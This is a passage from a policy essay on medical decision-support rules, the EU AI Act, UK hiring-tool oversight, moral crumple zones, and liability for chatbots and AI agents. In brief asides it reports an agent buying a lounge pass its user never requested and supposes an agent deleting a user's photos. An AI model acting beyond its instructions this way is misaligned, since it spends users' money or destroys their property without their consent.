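US rules on medical software depend more directly on the output. Software that supports clinical decisions can fall outside the legal definition of a medical device, and its developer then does not need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding FDA guidance reissued on 29 January, interprets the four conditions for this exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or certain signals, such as a continuous heart trace. It must work from medical information, support a professional's judgment without directing it, and let the professional review the basis for its recommendations.

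The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software that gave a single, specific answer as a device. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions for not being a device. As FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) explains, this does not mean the agency has decided that such software meets all the conditions. The table gives examples from the guidance.

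| What the software provides | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| A ranked list of cancer drugs, with the supporting studies and how they match the patient | Not a device |
| One antibiotic to consider, based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotic use | Does not intend to enforce the device rules |
| The risk of a future cardiovascular event, based on weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Does not intend to enforce the device rules |
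| The risk of such an event within 24 hours | Regulates it as a device |
| An alarm for sepsis | Regulates it as a device |
| A ranked list of depression treatments, without the full studies behind it | Regulates it as a device |

A sepsis alarm gives less specific guidance than a recommendation for a particular antibiotic, but the FDA regulates it more strictly, mainly because it is urgent. The FDA considers clinicians unlikely to be able to review the basis for urgent advice, and notes that automation bias increases when people must act quickly. The distinction is sensible because an hour's delay matters much more in septic shock than in choosing a drug for high cholesterol.

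A doctor who has time to review the advice may still miss a mistake, as the trial of ChatGPT's advice in Pakistan showed. The exemption depends on whether the software is intended to make review possible, so a developer can qualify without showing that doctors catch the software's errors.

The FDA's classification also doesn't determine who must compensate an injured patient. If software falls outside the device rules, the hospital and its doctors must do more of the checking, but a court would still have to decide whether they or the developer was at fault.

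### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, covers scores, recommendations and actions in one definition. It defines an AI system as one that infers how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 6*). The strictest duties for systems in use apply to "high-risk" ones. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its purpose. The listed purposes include assessing creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and helping courts.

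A system with a listed purpose can be exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk and only performs a limited task, such as preparing for a human assessment. According to the European Commission's *Article 6*, this exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for example to predict whether they will repay a loan. A credit agency therefore can't avoid the high-risk rules by calling its score preparatory, even if lenders give the score little weight. The agency's duties under these rules don't depend on the lender's conduct, which avoids the main objection to the SCHUFA ruling.

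The exemption matters more for software that gathers or sorts documents. In May 2026, the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. According to Cuatrecasas' *Draft guidelines AI systems*, the Commission wants the exemptions read narrowly. A component would not qualify if it belonged to a larger system, including an agent, whose combined outputs materially influence a decision about a person. For example, a developer could not split a hiring agent into smaller tools and claim an exemption for each.

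Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The developer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not specify what share of errors these people must catch.

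These duties do not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026 because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The table combines the regulation's dates with those in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* (2026).

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | 2 February 2025, with additions on 2 December 2026 |
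| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Telling people when they are dealing with a chatbot | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as credit and hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

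Other high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt until their design changes significantly. So in December 2026, a European bank's customers can rely on the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling, but not yet on the AI Act's duty of human oversight.

One ban already in force does depend on a human's role in the assessment. The Act prohibits predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. It allows AI that supports a human assessment of a person's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. A person who signs off on a score must therefore also have evidence that did not come from it.

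### Employers who called their software decision support

For *Recruitment rewired* (2026), more than 30 employers volunteered information about their automated hiring tools to the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO found evidence that employers were in practice using the tools to make solely automated decisions. Most employers thought the tools only supported decisions, because managers looked at the scores and chose whom to take forward.

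The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of the same report, describes a tool that rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager can see every candidate's answers and is trained to review them all, but studies the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classifies the red candidates' rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a person clicked the button, so the same tool makes recommendations about some candidates and decisions about others.

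The ICO considers human involvement meaningful if a person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. The person must also consider whether each candidate's automated result is appropriate. Setting the tool's criteria in advance does not count, because nobody is then considering a particular candidate.

Meeting this standard takes up much of the time the software was meant to save. If a tool rates 600 of 1,000 applicants red and a fair review takes five minutes, reviewing those 600 would take 50 hours. The ICO also cites an industry survey of 1,000 recruitment and personnel staff, in which 37% reported fully automating rejections. The ICO's own evidence came from employers who volunteered, not from an audit, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Employers with the worst practices may also have been less willing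 to take part.

*Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes UK rules that took effect on 5 February and replaced a general ban on significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, an employer may now make such a decision if it informs the applicant and lets them comment, contest the decision and get a person to intervene. Stricter limits apply to sensitive information, such as health data.

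The Act uses a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if nobody has "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. An approval prompt that a tired officer always accepts would probably provide that opportunity, though it would fail the ICO's test.

A US court has considered whether the software company can be responsible as well as the employer. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells hiring software, after applying unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs with companies that used it. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the discrimination claims to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, meaning on their behalf. The complaint alleged that Workday's software did not only apply the employers' criteria but recommended some candidates and rejected others. The judge had to assume at that stage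 that the allegations were true, so the ruling established that such a company could be liable but did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

### Oversight that makes a bad system acceptable

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and argues that such requirements can do harm. Some of the policies restrict decisions made without a person, some require that staff can override the software, and others require human involvement to be meaningful. Green concludes from research on human judgment that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them.

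Policies that require human review can make a flawed system look acceptable. Suppose a welfare agency wants to use a score that often wrongly flags honest claimants for fraud. If the law permits the score because a caseworker reviews every flag, the agency may never have to show that the score is good enough. If the caseworkers seldom catch its errors, the requirement has made the system easier to introduce without making it much safer. The agency and the software company can also blame the caseworker when something goes wrong.

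Green therefore wants the agency to bear the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and present evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case and decide whether to approve it. For the welfare score, the agency might test the oversight by planting known errors in a trial and counting how many the caseworkers found.

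The evidence from courts and flight simulators supports much of this argument, but not its strongest version. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County did resist wrong scores, so oversight can work when people have independent information. Green's proposal allows for this, because an agency could present evidence that its oversight works. A test before adoption would still have to resemble the real job, since people may become less careful after months of routine approvals.

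### Operators who take the blame

The person overseeing a system may also be blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article, *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the operator absorbs the blame, protecting the reputation of the technology and its makers.

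One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only whether the system had signalled the valve to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve was shut. Another case is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 into the Atlantic, which killed 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected. The pilots had to fly by hand in conditions for which they had little practice, and they stalled the aircraft.

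The operators made serious mistakes in both accidents. Elish argues that public accounts concentrated on those mistakes and paid less attention to the design that had made them likely. Two accidents are too few to show how often this happens, and investigators also criticised the equipment and training.

A later case shows how far legal responsibility can diverge from control. In 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Investigators found that the software was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. The safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver could probably have prevented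 the death by watching the road, so the case only partly fits Elish's argument. But people are bad at constantly monitoring a system that seldom needs their attention, which is what the job required.

Approval prompts could put an agent's user in the same position. If the user approves a destructive command after fifty harmless ones, the log will record that a person authorised it, but not that nearly everyone would have made the same mistake, as Anthropic's experiment suggests they would.

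Albright's evidence from Kentucky seems to show the opposite, because a recommendation there apparently protected judges from blame. The difference probably depends on whether the person followed the advice and whether someone with authority had endorsed it. An operator who is expected to catch the machine's errors has nobody to share the blame with.

### Why keep a person anyway

Green objects to treating a person's presence in a decision as proof of safety, and Elish objects to holding people responsible for things they can't control. Neither objection shows that people should be removed from decisions. A person may still notice that the software has the wrong patient's allergy list, or hear an explanation that isn't in the data. Someone also has to be able to change the result when an affected person shows that it is wrong.

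People's time may be better spent reviewing decisions after a complaint than approving every decision. If 20 of the 600 rejected applicants object, a manager has time to read those applications properly, and each objection gives the manager a reason to doubt the score. But this only works if applicants know that software rejected them and have the confidence to object. A review after a complaint also comes too late if the system has taken an action that can't be reversed.

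Responsibility should fall, as far as possible, on whoever had control over the decision. A doctor who had ten minutes, the relevant records and the authority to refuse can fairly be held responsible for approving a bad order. If the hospital gave the doctor forty orders to sign in those ten minutes, the hospital bears most of the responsibility. The ICO's test of authority, discretion and competence fits this principle well, but it should also include time.

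### What a chatbot tells people

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia considered who is responsible when a chatbot, rather than an employee, gives a customer wrong information. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, and Air Canada later refused to refund the difference.

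Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. In February 2024 the tribunal said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had no duty to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

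The decision does not bind other courts. It rested on negligent misrepresentation, which requires a failure to take reasonable care, so a company with strong evidence of careful testing might have had a better defence. Air Canada provided no information about how its chatbot worked.

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in effect since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that someone else was partly at fault, or that the AI didn't cause it.

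Courts have been less consistent about false statements by general-purpose chatbots. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The journalist had seen warnings about errors and had not believed the claim, and Walters could show neither fault by the company nor damage. A Hamburg court was stricter in September 2025, issuing an interim order against xAI over a false claim by its chatbot, Grok, about a campaign group's funding.

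The user's reason for trusting the answer helps explain why the Air Canada and OpenAI cases ended differently. Moffatt asked an airline about its own fares and relied on the reply, while the journalist asked a general chatbot about a lawsuit and checked the answer. Under this reasoning, a hospital whose chatbot gave patients wrong instructions about their own treatment would be closer to Air Canada's position than to OpenAI's.

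### What an agent buys or agrees to

An agent can also commit its user to a contract. Under the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, software agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions or the terms. A federal statute of 2000 requires that the software's action be legally attributable to the person it binds. The 1999 act's drafters anticipated programs that would act autonomously and left courts to adapt the rules to them.

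If an agent buys a $25 airport lounge pass that its user didn't ask for, as in Yan's experiment, the seller has a strong argument that the user is bound by the purchase, because the user set the agent to work and gave it a way to pay. The 1999 Act lets an individual undo some mistakes made when dealing with another party's software, if that software offered no chance to correct them. That provision was written for errors like typing 100 instead of 10, and it is much less clear whether it covers a mistake by the person's own agent.

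The leading ruling on mistaken automated contracts is Singapore's *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). After a fault on the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine, trading programs made deals at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the deals the next day, and the Court of Appeal held that this broke its contract with the trading firm B2C2. A contract can be void if one side knew that the other was mistaken. Because a program cannot know anything, the majority considered what B2C2's programmer knew. He had included the extreme price as a fallback and had not known that others would trade at it by mistake.

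This method works for a program that follows fixed rules, as B2C2's did, but it is difficult to apply to a language model that negotiates a price nobody programmed. A court could look instead at what the user had told the agent to do, what the user knew about its behaviour, or whether the other side should have realised something was wrong. These tests would give different answers if, for example, an agent exploited an obvious pricing error that its user never saw. Users and developers can reduce the uncertainty by setting spending limits and requiring confirmation before a purchase, but a seller who doesn't know about a limit may still be able to enforce a contract that exceeds it.

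### Injuries and lost data

A developer may also have to pay for harm even if it was not careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so a person injured by defective software can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. The directive's rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can presume that the product was defective, that the defect caused the harm, or both, if the claimant shows that this is likely and the court finds the technical evidence excessively difficult for the claimant to obtain or explain.

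If a sepsis agent ordered a dangerous dose because of a defect, the patient could claim against the agent's maker and might also have a claim against the hospital for poor supervision. The directive also covers the destruction of data not used for professional purposes, so someone whose agent deleted their family photographs could have a claim, but a company that lost its code would have to claim under other law.

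It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a person charged for an unwanted lounge pass would have to rely on contract law or prove that someone was at fault. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.
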